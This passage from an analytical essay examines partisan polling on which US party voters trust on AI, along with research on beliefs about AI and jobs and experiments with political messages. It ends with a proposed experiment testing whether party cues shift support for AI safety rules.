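The two polls may disagree partly by chance. The Republican lead in the Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error. When two shares are both around 40 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between them is almost double the margin on either one. With a three-point margin on each share, the lead could be anywhere from about seven points for Republicans to three or four for Democrats, so a small Democratic advantage would be consistent with both polls.

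Quinnipiac's poll at the end of September found a large Democratic lead on AI, 42 to 29 per cent. Timing could account for some of the difference from the Times/Siena result. The Times/Siena interviews were over by 15 September, just as warnings about AI were filling the news and Trump was attacking "doomers" online. Rasmussen interviewed voters on 16, 17 and 20 September. If the argument cost Republicans some trust on AI, the Rasmussen and Quinnipiac polls would have picked it up.

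The answer options also have a large effect on how many people name a party. In the Times/Siena poll, 82 per cent of voters did, compared with 71 per cent in Quinnipiac's. YouGov's poll, *Party Handling of Issues*, also let adults answer "both about the same", which 30 per cent chose, or "not sure", which 33 per cent chose. Only 38 per cent named a party, with 20 per cent choosing Republicans and 18 per cent Democrats.

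So many people who name a party when pressed seem to have no real preference. They may choose the party they normally support, or the one they associate with technology or with caution, and small differences in wording can change which of these comes to mind. Rasmussen asked the same voters whether the government needed to regulate AI. If that question came first, it might have made them more inclined to name the party that usually favours regulation, but Rasmussen's public summary doesn't give the order of the questions. It also doesn't give the size of the Democratic advantage.

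Quinnipiac's other results support the idea that opinions are weak. When asked which party would do a better job on AI, 16 per cent of voters gave no opinion, compared with 4 to 6 per cent on each of the other six issues, from health care to corruption. Earlier in the year, an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that voters trusted neither party to deal with AI adequately.

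In the Times/Siena poll, trust in the parties on AI varied more by age and sex than the overall result suggests. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by six among women. Trust in each party among people who actually vote could therefore change a good deal depending on which of these groups turn out.

### Beliefs about who wins and loses

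The best evidence that the public is already dividing along party lines comes from research on jobs. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how they thought AI would affect workers and consumers. It used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers. A significant share of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and these beliefs already lined up with people's party preferences.

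Beatrice Magistro, a political scientist, describes four groups with different views of how AI affects workers. "Complementers" think AI makes workers more capable, "Substituters" think it replaces them, "Skeptics" have no decisive view, and "Uncertains" are unsure. Substituters favour restrictive policies, such as taxes on automation and caps on immigration. Complementers favour policies that help people adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who have to take a worse-paid job.

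If each party adopts one of these accounts of AI, its supporters will already be inclined to believe it. But the policies include a tax on automation, an idea more common on the left, and a cap on immigration, which is more common on the right, so politicians from either party could try to win over the Substituters.

Borwein and colleagues describe beliefs "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines", but they surveyed people only once. Magistro plans to test whether the gap between the parties is growing by surveying 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months and comparing how views change in each party, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. With about 900 supporters of each party per wave, the gap would have to change by six or seven points between any two waves before she could be confident that the change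 wasn't due to chance.

Annenberg's summer survey suggests that AI becomes partisan where it affects issues that already divide the parties. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment (58 to 37 per cent) and jobs (66 to 50), but only nine points more likely to expect harm to privacy or to children's safety online. In the earlier survey, 57 per cent of each party expected AI to be good for medical research. Americans' politics has long predicted how much they worry about pollution, and they may simply be applying the same worry to the power and water that data centres use.

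The lasting agreement on controlling AI is evidence against a partisan divide. In an Annenberg survey in the summer of 2026, most Republicans still said the government had done too little, and in a Quinnipiac University Poll in September, only 7 per cent of Americans thought AI guardrails were unimportant. Even if all of those people supported the same party, and that party made up a third of the public, they would be only 21 per cent of its supporters.

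Both findings can be true, because two people may disagree about whether AI will take jobs and still want companies to test it for other dangers. Support for safety rules could become partisan if one party made them part of its argument about jobs, or about climate and race, because the other party's supporters might then see the rules as belonging to their opponents. This has sometimes happened with state bills, which won votes from both parties when they concerned secrecy but lost Republican votes when they concerned discrimination.

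### Jobs, prices and offshoring

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They showed 6,000 people in the United States and Canada scenarios in which either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed prices and the number of jobs.

People cared about prices at least as much as about jobs in every scenario. They preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was especially strong among American Democrats, which the researchers describe as "an emerging partisan divide". Support among Republicans and Canadians varied more.

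This result may not contradict the 2026 polls, in which Democrats like AI less than Republicans do, because the experiment compared AI with offshoring. A Democrat may prefer AI only because she dislikes offshoring more. The experiment was also a single measurement, like Borwein and colleagues' survey.

The experiment also varied AI's effects on the economy rather than what politicians say about AI, so it suggests which arguments might work but didn't test them. A candidate who wants to turn voters against AI might do better to talk about household bills than layoffs. That would fit the UMass survey, in which people gave utility bills as one reason for opposing data centres.

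### Do politicians' messages change minds?

In October and early November 2024, just before the American election, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment on political messages about AI, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and the fourth read nothing.

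The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two and called the future uncertain. Before continuing, participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read.

Among people who read none of the statements, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The table shows how each statement changed that share and the share willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

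| Statement | Want politicians to intervene (change in points) | Willing to sign a petition (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements therefore changed opinion in the expected direction, but none made people more willing to act. The petitions were real, and participants could follow a link to sign. About 43 per cent of the whole sample intended to sign one, but only about 3 per cent did.

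Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarization, which they measure by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition rather than the balanced one. Among people willing to sign a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose by about four percentage points after the optimistic statement and six after the balanced statement. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic about AI and jobs.

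Battiston and colleagues found that political ideology made no significant difference to how people responded to the statements. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information made people with opposed worldviews disagree more. Battiston and colleagues also scored participants on Kahan's two worldview scales, but only to check whether people with different values reacted differently to the statements. They did not relate those values to views of AI.

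The effects had disappeared about two months later, when a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. If the groups were about equal in size, a survey that large would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect a third as large.

These results don't show what would happen if AI became a party issue. The politician in the statements was invented and had no party, so a Republican reader had no reason to associate the message with either party. The study used an invented politician so that nobody would mistake the statements for a real leader's speech, which was sensible for testing arguments. But supporters of both parties could like a petition equally and still differ widely on other questions, so the study's measure of polarization is not the distance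 between the parties.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No one seems to have published an experiment on whether a party cue changes people's views on regulating AI. Toscano and Stone came close when they randomly varied a candidate's party and position on state AI laws, but they measured whether people would vote for the candidate, not whether people's own views changed. The failed attempts to persuade conservatives by moral reframing changed the argument but didn't vary which party supported it.

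A good test would describe one specific rule to everybody, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases its most powerful systems. Republicans and Democrats supported that rule equally in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, at 72 per cent each, so any gap that appeared would have to come from the experiment or from chance. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

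- the rule alone, with no mention of any politician
- the rule with Republican support
- the rule with Democratic support
- the rule with support from both parties

Researchers could give truthful party cues about the FRONTIER Act because it has sponsors from both parties. They could name only the Republican sponsors to one group and only the Democratic sponsors to another. Few voters have heard of those sponsors, so the cue would be weak. Mentioning Trump's position would be a stronger cue, and it could truthfully point in either direction because he has mostly opposed strict rules but has also signed an order that added some oversight.

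The experiment would need roughly 5,000 to 6,500 people, with between 600 and 800 supporters of each party in every version, to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point change in the partisan gap. Most polls of AI opinion have about 1,000 respondents. A poll of that size could detect only a very strong cue, and if it found nothing, people might wrongly conclude that cues don't matter.

If Republican support for the tests stayed near 72 per cent after people learned that Trump opposed strict rules, that would be good evidence that the present agreement is firm. If it fell to 45 per cent, that would suggest the agreement depends a lot on Republicans not knowing where Trump stands. The 42 per cent who weren't sure about his AI policy suggest that many don't know.

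Half of the participants should also read a strong argument for or against the rule. This would help distinguish people who follow their party only when they lack other information from those who follow it even against a good argument. A debate in Congress would give voters both party cues and arguments.

Researchers should repeat the test with proposals to temporarily ban more powerful AI, let AI decide welfare claims, and legally protect AI that can suffer. People may have firmer views on some of these than on others, and a cue should matter most on the issues they have thought about least. A second interview two months later would show whether the cue's effect lasted longer than the effects of Battiston and colleagues' statements. A cue's effect might last longer in real politics, because party leaders repeat their messages and an experiment usually delivers its message only once.
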